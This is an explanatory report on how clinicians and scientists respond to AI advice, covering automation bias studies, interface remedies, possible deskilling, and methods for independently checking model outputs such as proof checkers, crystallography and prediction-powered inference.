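Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found 29% more cancers when they used software, with almost no increase in false recalls, while Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gained nothing on average. MASAI compared reading with software against reading without it and had no group in which the software decided alone. It therefore can't show whether radiologists with software outperform both radiologists alone and software alone, and it can't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' negative figures. The MASAI and Agarwal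 results still differ on whether software improves on unaided radiologists, and that difference needs explaining.

The difference between the tasks probably matters a lot. Mammography software marks a spot, and the radiologist can judge the tissue there for herself. CheXpert's list of probabilities didn't show the radiologists where to look. They could only decide how much weight to give each number, which they turned out to be bad at. Most screening mammograms are also clearly normal, and CheXpert helped radiologists most when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality.

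The Swedish trial also used the software's score to decide which mammograms got a second reader, so part of the benefit may have come from directing radiologists' attention to the right women. Agarwal and colleagues' rule similarly uses the AI's output to decide who reads each case. Assigning cases this way doesn't require a radiologist to combine probabilities correctly.

The order of reading is a weaker explanation. The Swedish radiologists had to examine the images before they turned on the marks, which might have protected their independent judgement. But 35 of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also read every case alone before they saw the AI's output, and they showed no clear gain either. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors who saw the model's output first did at least as well as the others.

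The studies also measured different outcomes. A biopsy can confirm a cancer that screening software marks and a radiologist would have missed. Agarwal and colleagues compared CheXpert with the opinions of specialists, so anything it detected that most of them had not counted as an error, even if it was correct. They may therefore have underestimated how much the AI could contribute, though by an unknown amount.

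Practice may also have helped, since the Swedish radiologists used the software for about 20 months, long enough to learn which marks to dismiss. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving radiologists marks for some patients and only probabilities for others, in cases where a biopsy or later follow-up has established the diagnosis.

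## Why do experts misjudge a model's advice, and what helps?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In other experiments, doctors have shown automation bias, accepting advice that was wrong. Researchers usually study this bias by deliberately showing experts false suggestions and recording how they respond.

### Experiments that plant wrong advice

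In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. The researchers supplied a suggested rating for each mammogram, but the radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that can lead to unnecessary tests.

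In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real software and mistakes it had actually made. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery, and it can burst. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, often a loop in a blood vessel.

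The table shows how often radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study rated a mammogram correctly, and how often those in Kim and colleagues' study were certain that a wrongly marked spot was not an aneurysm.

| Experience | Mammogram, right suggestion | Mammogram, wrong suggestion | Harmless spot, no mark shown | Same spot, false mark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
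| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies. The false marks had no clear effect on the very experienced aneurysm readers, although the study included only three such readers. The inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings when they saw the marks, compared with 9 when they didn't. But the software helped them find every real aneurysm, up from 69% without it. A hospital might reasonably accept some extra MRI scans in return, so automation bias alone doesn't show that the software does harm.

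*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had received 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large.

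Software can also mislead an expert by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, but the result matters for screening because many interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, did not receive the top AI score at the previous round.

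### What the experiments leave uncertain

The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms and half of the written cases, far more often than hospitals would tolerate. Suppose inexperienced radiologists are right 80% of the time with good advice and 20% with bad advice, regardless of how often the advice is bad. Overall, they would be right about 62% of the time if 30% of the advice were bad, and about 79% of the time if 2% were bad.

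The mix may make people more or less wary of the advice, though. A radiologist who notices several silly suggestions in one session may become suspicious of the rest, but if her software makes only one mistake a month, she may stop looking for mistakes and be more likely to miss each one. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a clinic, where errors also have consequences for patients.

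Dratsch and colleagues also showed every mammogram with a suggestion, so the gap between 80% and 20% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Qazi's trial has the same limitation, because both groups could consult GPT-4o. Every doctor had also taken the course, so the trial shows that training didn't make them immune but can't show whether it helped.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic estimate. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Earlier medical studies found rates between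 6% and 11%. The experts were still more accurate overall with the AI.

Even the 7% may be slightly too high as a measure of the AI's influence. The experts had to place the percentage on the correct side of 25%, and someone who estimates 24% one week may estimate 26% two weeks later without any advice. A group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

Hospital records avoid the artificial setting of experiments but are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers five years of scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, after a hospital system introduced detection software in 2019. Disagreement between radiologists and the software fell sharply in the first two years and then levelled off. The share of scans on which only the radiologist saw a clot stayed at 2% to 3%, so the fall came from scans that the software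 had flagged. This could mean that radiologists started to defer to the flags, or that they learned to recognise clots they used to miss.

### Why experts follow bad advice and ignore good advice

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one encounters. Psychologists often measure the pull of advice with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

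Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI predicts 40%, and she settles on 30%. The weight of advice is 0.5. One common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if her first estimate was right, the laboratory may now run the test on a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation.

If an expert's estimate and a model's are independent and equally good, the best policy is to average them, which gives the model's advice a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. In their study, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. They call this anchoring, but it would be harmful only if the experts gave bad predictions as much weight as good ones, or gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified.

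Early success probably builds trust. Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions to make the supposed product credible, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct detections beforehand. Neither study included a group without this introduction, so their results don't show how much it contributed. But a new user of good software would have much the same experience, since most of its outputs are right. Checking also feels pointless when errors are rare. If one output in a hundred is wrong, a radiologist who checks carefully will usually go through dozens of correct outputs before she finds an error.

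In the pathology study, experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure. They did not accept wrong predictions more often, but when they did follow the AI into an error, their answers were further from the truth. Studies in other fields have found both more and less reliance on software under time pressure.

NEJM Clinician calls the risk from language models a "fluency trap", because their errors can sound plausible. The explanation makes sense, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. Language models' advice is also harder for a doctor to check than image software's. She can look at a marked spot on a scan in a few seconds, but to check a well-written argument for a diagnosis, she has to redo most of the diagnostic reasoning.

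Some automation bias may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. But the evidence is mixed. Sossavi and colleagues' second readers were more willing to overturn mistakes made by the software than mistakes made by a colleague.

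Doctors may also follow a flag they don't believe. Two readers in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to order a follow-up for a marked spot because of possible legal trouble, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Better training in reading scans wouldn't remove that legal concern.

Frequent false alarms may have the opposite effect and lead experts to trust a model too little. About 88% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan were false, so a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would have been right nearly nine times out of ten and had very little feedback to suggest she should stop. This is an inference, because the study measured how the model performed and not how staff responded. It would explain why the same person might trust mammography software too much and sepsis alerts too little.

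A good remedy therefore has to help experts distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Simply telling them to be more sceptical would reduce automation bias but make automation neglect worse.

### Giving an opinion before seeing the output

An expert who commits to an opinion before seeing a model's advice can't anchor on that advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their opinion before seeing the AI's output, and could then change it.

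The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. They reported 65% of the findings that it flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. But this applied to good and bad advice alike. On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, the results were:

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the output at once | 96% | 62% |
| Gave an opinion first | 94% | 66% |

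Overall accuracy was about the same, 91% for those who saw the output at once and 90% for those who answered first. The AI alone was right 94% of the time. Those who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. Answering first protected them from bad advice mainly by making them less responsive to all advice. They also found the AI less useful, though the extra step didn't noticeably lengthen the work.

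The order made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into those. If so, experts may be harder to sway with a flag in practice than in experiments where nothing is at stake.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first were much more willing to revise. One difference is that, after reading the model's critique, they had to either change their answer or explicitly keep it, which may have made them reconsider in a way that a list of flags did not. But the tasks were very different, and answering first gave no advantage in this trial either.

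The case for having the expert answer before seeing the model's advice is therefore weaker than it seems. It makes most sense when the model is less accurate than the expert, or when the hospital wants a record of her independent opinion to compare with the model's. If the model is more accurate, making her less responsive to it will probably cause more errors than it prevents.

### Explaining the output

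Many designers hope that an explanation will reveal when a model is relying on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave clinicians written cases with predictions from either a normal model or a deliberately biased one, and showed some clinicians an image explanation highlighting what the model had used.

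Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they had the normal model with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they had the biased model. The explanations did not prevent this harm, though they should have made the bias easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed clinicians that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

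In one study, explaining a helpful model's predictions added little to surgeons' accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced it. The final 0.8-point increase could easily be chance, and practice may have contributed because the surgeons always saw the map last.

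The same review describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which explanations showing how an image would have to change to get a different output scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. An explanation that made people trust every output more would score well on such a questionnaire and could still increase automation bias.

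These studies mostly tested explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, so they don't settle whether models that people can follow from the start would help. They show that giving experts a reason to doubt an output isn't enough to make them doubt it.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can also slow people down to encourage them to think about the problem for themselves. In experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review, some participants saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it, and others had to wait while a deliberately slow program loaded. These "cognitive forcing" methods made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI, but also took more time.

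Most of the participants in this research were not experts, and experts have settled habits that may be harder to interrupt. Qazi's first trial also gives some reason for doubt, because doctors could choose whether to consult GPT-4o and its errors still misled them. A delay would slow breast screening considerably, because radiologists spend only about a minute on each woman. It might be worthwhile if limited to the few cases where the expert and the model disagree.

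Thinking longer also can't give experts knowledge they don't have. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as biased thinking does, and that training doctors to avoid biases has had inconsistent results. An inexperienced radiologist may study a false mark for a long time and still not recognise the harmless loop in the artery.

### Showing how reliable the output is

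Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that software should show the probability of each output. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggests that this won't be enough, since the radiologists misjudged the probabilities CheXpert gave them.

A simpler display could show the expert when to rely on the output. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented in Chicago in early December 2026. Their software sorts each mammogram into one of three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, or uncertain, in which case the radiologist should rely on her own judgement.

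Sensitivity was 62% for radiologists without help, 73% with ordinary AI and about 95% with the zones. Specificity and AUC did not change significantly. The radiologists may simply have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious, without getting better at ranking cases, and a small study could easily miss the resulting false alarms. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared were cancers, so the test set also had a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme would. Bahl herself says larger studies are needed.

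The zones are also appealing because they resemble the rule Agarwal and colleagues derived for assigning cases. In uncertain cases, however, Bahl's software only advises the radiologist to rely on her own judgment, while under the rule she would usually not see the prediction.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct warning in a new trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three language models from other families.

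Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that changing the display can reduce automation bias among doctors, because the trial was randomised and measured the quality of their reasoning. The trial can't show which cue was responsible. The traffic light seems more likely, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every case and so can't help a doctor decide which recommendation to reject.

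If the traffic light caused the improvement, it did so by adding a second opinion from other models. That is useful for errors that researchers have inserted into one model's answer, since the other models have no reason to share them. It is less useful for natural errors because, as the pooled diagnoses described earlier showed, two language models are more likely to choose the same wrong diagnosis than a doctor and a model are. When all the models make the same mistake, the light may be green, which gives the doctor a reason to trust the wrong answer. A trial using the models' own errors would show how often this happens.

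### Pointing out what the recommendation leaves out

Amin and colleagues proposed displays that separate the new information in a model's advice from what the expert already knows. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, built something similar. In their medical example, one model predicts heart trouble from an X-ray, and a doctor also has the written radiology report. A language model reads the report and lists only the findings that the prediction doesn't already reflect. Its training rewards it for choosing findings with a high value, defined as

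value = best possible result with the prediction and the findings − best possible result with the prediction alone

A finding such as fluid around the lungs can be important and still have no value by this measure if the prediction already accounts for it. The list is therefore meant to prevent double counting.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 232 people recruited online, who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They were right 49.8% of the time with only a recommendation from one group of human raters, and 60.9% of the time with a list of what the recommendation had missed. With the direct prediction of a strong model, which contained more useful information than the list, they were right only 48.2% of the time.

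That contrast is striking because the participants could already read the whole conversation. The list added no new information, but it showed them where to look, and they could check it. In this respect it resembles a mark on a mammogram more than a probability. However, the participants were not experts, and toxicity is partly a matter of opinion. For the medical version, Guo and colleagues only interviewed two physicians. Both found most of the listed findings relevant, and one noticed that the list had left out a patient's history of heart problems. It is not yet known whether such lists make doctors more accurate.

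### Losing the skill to check

All these remedies depend on an expert who can recognise a mistake once she looks for it. Regular use of software might weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres, which had introduced software that marks possible polyps.

The team looked only at colonoscopies that doctors had done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection in an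 analysis that also included the patients' age and sex.

Critics have focused on the study's before-and-after design. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that other changes in the patients, the season or a wider trend may have affected the result, and that the study can't show whether the effect lasts. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors. Budzyń and Romańczyk see that experience as a reason to take the result more seriously. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, they said the drop appeared at several centres and among most of the 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that it "points to a genuine change in behavior".

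Behaviour can change without a loss of skill. A doctor used to seeing boxes around polyps may search the screen less actively when the boxes are absent, and might recover quickly once she noticed. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspects over-reliance is part of the cause. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Following the same doctors for longer, with regular sessions without the software, would help show whether they had lost skill or were searching less actively.

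*Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which similar software raised the detection rate by 9 and 14 points, more than the Polish doctors' rate fell when they worked without it. That drop could still matter even if the software is always available, because the expert is also supposed to find what the software misses. If she searches less for herself, she will find fewer of those polyps, much as the British readers found fewer of the cancers that their AI had missed.

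The problem could be worse for doctors still in training. Experience was the strongest protection against false marks in both the mammogram and the aneurysm studies, and the experienced radiologists probably learned much of their skill without such software. A trainee who always reads with it may never get the same practice. Having trainees read some cases alone and then compare their answers with the confirmed diagnosis would be an easy precaution, even though the evidence for lost skill is still weak.

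## How do scientists confirm what a model suggests?

A radiologist who doubts a model's flag can often only look at the same image again. Scientists usually have more time, and many can test a model's suggestion with a method that doesn't depend on the model. These tests vary widely in cost and in how conclusive they are.

### Proofs and calculations

Mathematicians have the cheapest and most conclusive tests. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler guessed that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found that four are enough:

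27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so Euler was wrong. As with the theorem about knots, it doesn't matter how anyone found the numbers.

Most theorems need an argument as well as a calculation. Mathematicians can verify these arguments with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of logical rules. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small, well-studied core of the program checks it line by line. A model that produced a thousand faulty proofs for every good one could still be useful, because the checker would reject the faulty ones with very little effort. When a proof passes, mathematicians don't need a likelihood ratio to weigh it, and their trust in the model adds no further support.

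People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind, because the program can't do this. If someone left out a condition while translating the theorem, the proof may be correct but prove something else. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

AI has changed mathematics sooner than biology, probably in part because mathematical results are easier to check. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Peter Hall, 2026) describes AI companies publishing new proofs to show off their models, while biologists and chemists have seen much less change. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to check what it does.

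### The predicted shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and what it does in the body depends on that shape. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and biologists can look up its predictions for about 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the distances between that part of the chain and its surroundings would match an experimental structure. Biologists treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and a score of 70 or more as moderate to high. Because pLDDT measures only local confidence, both halves of a protein can score well and still be in the wrong position relative to each other. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate for relative positions, called the predicted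 aligned error.

The usual experimental test is X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, measure how it scatters X-rays, and calculate a map showing where the electrons are dense. They then fit a model of the atoms into the map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

A deposited model is itself an interpretation, so when an AlphaFold prediction disagrees with one, either could be wrong. Some researchers had suggested that the predictions might be more accurate. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by comparing both with 102 density maps they had calculated without any information from the deposited models. AlphaFold predictions had helped to produce the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted much better, with an average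 correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for the predictions.

They also measured how far each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its position in the deposited model. The distances are in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
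| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because proteins are flexible and the same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of crystals of the same protein and found a median difference of 0.3 Å, with 5% of the atoms differing by more than 2 Å. AlphaFold's most confident predictions were off by about twice as much as flexibility would explain.

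The confidence score is still informative because errors grow steadily larger as it falls. DeepMind found that the score was as likely to be too low as too high. But most errors are tiny and a few are huge, so a biologist can't assume that a score of 95 means a small error for every atom.

The mistakes also affect the parts of a protein that biologists care about. Each amino acid has a side chain, a group of atoms that sticks out from the main chain and often takes part in the protein's chemical reactions. Predictions made with at least moderate confidence put 7% of the side chains in positions that the X-ray data clearly ruled out. Terwilliger and colleagues found the same rate, 53 of 733, among the amino acids that the original publications had mentioned by name, presumably because they mattered.

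Whether this is good enough depends on what the biologist wants to know. An error of 1 Å hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins whose shapes differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it can matter a lot when working out whether a drug fits into a pocket. The version of AlphaFold in this study also did not model drugs, metal ions or other molecules that can change a protein's shape, though AlphaFold 3 models many of these. And the proteins in the study were easier to predict than most, with 86% of their amino acids scoring above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

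Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and verifying the details that matter. A prediction can also make the experiment that tests it easier. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phase, the timing of the waves, which researchers need to calculate the electron density map. They can recover the phase by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as that starting point even where every structure in the archive had failed.

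This makes the test a little less independent, because a wrong prediction could leave traces in the map used to check it. Crystallographers guard against that by setting aside some of their measurements and never fitting the model to them. If the finished model doesn't match these measurements reasonably well, something is wrong with it. Terwilliger and colleagues used only maps that had passed such a test.

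### Proteins that don't exist yet

A designed protein has no natural structure to compare it with, so researchers make it and test whether it does what they wanted. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published the results of such tests in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its model GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, or 10.9%, showed signs of binding, with at least one success for each target. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test.

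That is slightly worse than the flags at Johns Hopkins, 13.6% of which turned out to be cancer. But a failed design only uses up some of a laboratory's money and a testing slot, and no patient has to come back for more tests. If every design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test about 20 to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, and at that rate 11 tests would be enough. The two percentages come from different studies, so they are only a rough guide to which model designs better proteins.

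GPT-6 did better in tests that started from proteins already known to bind, a much easier job than designing a binder from scratch. When it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound their targets. When it redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) still bound.

Binding is also only an early requirement for a medicine. A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory may do nothing useful in a patient, and finding out takes years and costs far more than a binding test. The binding test is cheap enough to run on hundreds of designs partly because it checks only for binding.

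OpenAI also ran MotifBench, a test that needs no laboratory because software judges whether a design has the required structural features. OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Such scores help scientists choose which designs to make, but only software has checked the designs, and they may still fail in the laboratory.

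### Forty new materials, or fewer

At the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software also interprets the experiments. The lab tried to make inorganic compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), language models trained on published papers proposed a recipe for each compound, and robots carried it out. Software then worked out what the robots had made, and another algorithm used the result to improve the recipe.

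*Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* repeats the original claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The accuracy of that claim depended on identifying the products correctly.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each compound produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern a proposed structure should produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated and measured patterns agree as well as possible. A good match is evidence for the structure, but another structure might match equally well.

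Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, two chemists outside the project, examined the results with their groups. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably compounds that chemists already knew.

The main problem was disorder. Suppose a predicted crystal contains two metals, each with its own fixed positions. In a disordered version, the two metals share those positions at random. A calculation that considers only ordered crystals may list the ordered version as a new compound, even though someone made the disordered one years ago. The two versions can have very similar diffraction patterns because their atoms are in nearly the same places. If Leeman and colleagues are right, the robots often made a good material that the software misidentified.

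The A-Lab team published a correction in 2026. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a reanalysis upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team also narrowed its claim of novelty to materials new to the prediction platform. The amended paper reports 36 compounds from 57 targets.

This resolves only part of the dispute. The team has conceded much of its claim to novelty, since a compound that is new to the platform may already be known to chemists. The two sides still disagree sharply about what the robots made. The team upholds 90% of the results, while its critics think most of the products were something else. The team also did the reanalysis itself. An outside laboratory could provide much better evidence than another analysis of the old patterns by remaking some of the disputed compounds and looking specifically for disorder.

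Nobody questions that the robots mixed, heated and measured powders for 17 days, and the dispute doesn't show that automated laboratories are a bad idea. But software that interprets diffraction patterns is another model with its own false positives. An expert who uses it to check a prediction needs to know how often it confirms the wrong compound, just as a radiologist needs to know how often a flag is false. The risk of a false confirmation is highest if both programs make the same mistake, and here the calculations and the automated analysis both neglected disorder.

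Other measurements are harder for software to misread. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to improve cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Measuring a recipe's yield of a known protein is simpler than recognising a crystal that nobody has seen before.

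Scientists have to check separately whether a compound is new, because a diffraction pattern can't show whether someone has made it before. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the much larger set of crystals predicted by DeepMind's GNoME and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), found that another model, MatterGen, predicted compounds that were already in its training data. Searching a database before making a compound takes very little effort, but the search needs to include disordered versions too.

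### Many predictions and a few trusted answers

Sometimes scientists care more about a total or an average than about any individual output. An ecologist, for example, may want to know what share of a forest people have cleared. A model can label thousands of satellite images, but if it tends to mistake dry grass for cleared land, labeling more images will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

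*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine many labels predicted by a model with a few trustworthy ones. In an invented example, an ecologist has satellite images of a whole forest but can afford to send people to only 400 plots.

1. She runs the model on images of 10,000 plots that nobody will visit. It labels 30% of them as cleared.
2. She picks another 400 plots at random and sends people to look at them. She also runs the model on their images.
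3. She compares the two sets of answers for the 400 plots. The model labelled 24 plots as cleared that weren't, and missed 8 that were. It therefore overstated clearing by 16 plots in 400, or 4 percentage points.
4. She subtracts this bias from the model's figure, which gives 26%.
5. She works out a margin of error that allows for chance in both sets of plots.

*PERRY* (2025), a paper on a related statistical problem, writes the estimate of an average like this:

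estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here f(X) is the model's label for an image X, and Y is the true answer, with 1 for cleared and 0 for not cleared. The first sum covers the N unvisited plots, and the second covers the n visited plots. The second term corrects for bias and is −0.04 in the example.

For large samples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of f(X) / N + variance of (Y − f(X)) / n)

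In the example, the model's labels have a variance of 0.21 and the differences between truth and label have a variance of 0.0784. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.21/10,000 + 0.0784/400), or about 2.9 percentage points. If the model also labelled 30% of the visited plots as cleared, the ecologist could have reached these answers:

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model's 10,000 labels | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
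| Use only the 400 visited plots | 26% | 21.7% to 30.3% |
| Combine them | 26% | 23.1% to 28.9% |

Relying on the model alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is in the wrong place. Using only the visited plots is safe but imprecise. To match the combined interval without the model, the ecologist would have to visit about 890 plots, so using the model saves her more than half of the fieldwork.

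The method requires no assumptions about the model, so it works even when the model is opaque. The formula's result depends mostly on the variance of the differences, which shrinks as the model gets better. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) confirms this in simulations, where the advantage over ordinary statistics grew as the labels became easier to predict.

A bad model widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid. If the model's labels had been coin tosses, the margin would have been about 6.6 points, wider than the 4.3 points from the visited plots alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model's labels. A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

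The trusted answers must meet three conditions. First, the 400 plots must be a random sample of the same forest. If people visited only plots near roads, where clearing is common and easy to see, the measured bias might be wrong for the rest. Second, as with calibration, the plots can't come from the model's training data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* shows how to train the model on some of the trusted answers and correct it with others, so little of the fieldwork is wasted. Third, the trusted answers must be right, which is easier to ensure for a forest plot than for a chest X-ray, where the reading treated as correct is the opinion of five specialists.

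The method also can't show whether any particular plot has been cleared. Similarly, a hospital could use it to estimate how many of its patients have a disease, but not to diagnose an individual patient.

### Discoveries that don't hold up

In 2019 Genevera Allen, a statistician at Rice University in Texas, warned scientists not to trust many of their machine-learning discoveries unless someone checked them. Lab Manager's *Can We Trust Scientific Discoveries Made Using Machine Learning?* (2019) gives her main example. Cancer researchers use clustering programs to sort patients into groups with similar genes, hoping to develop a drug for each group, but in some cases the groups in one study were completely different from those in another. Allen blamed programs that always return groups, even when the data contain none, and wanted new ones that could report how uncertain their results are.

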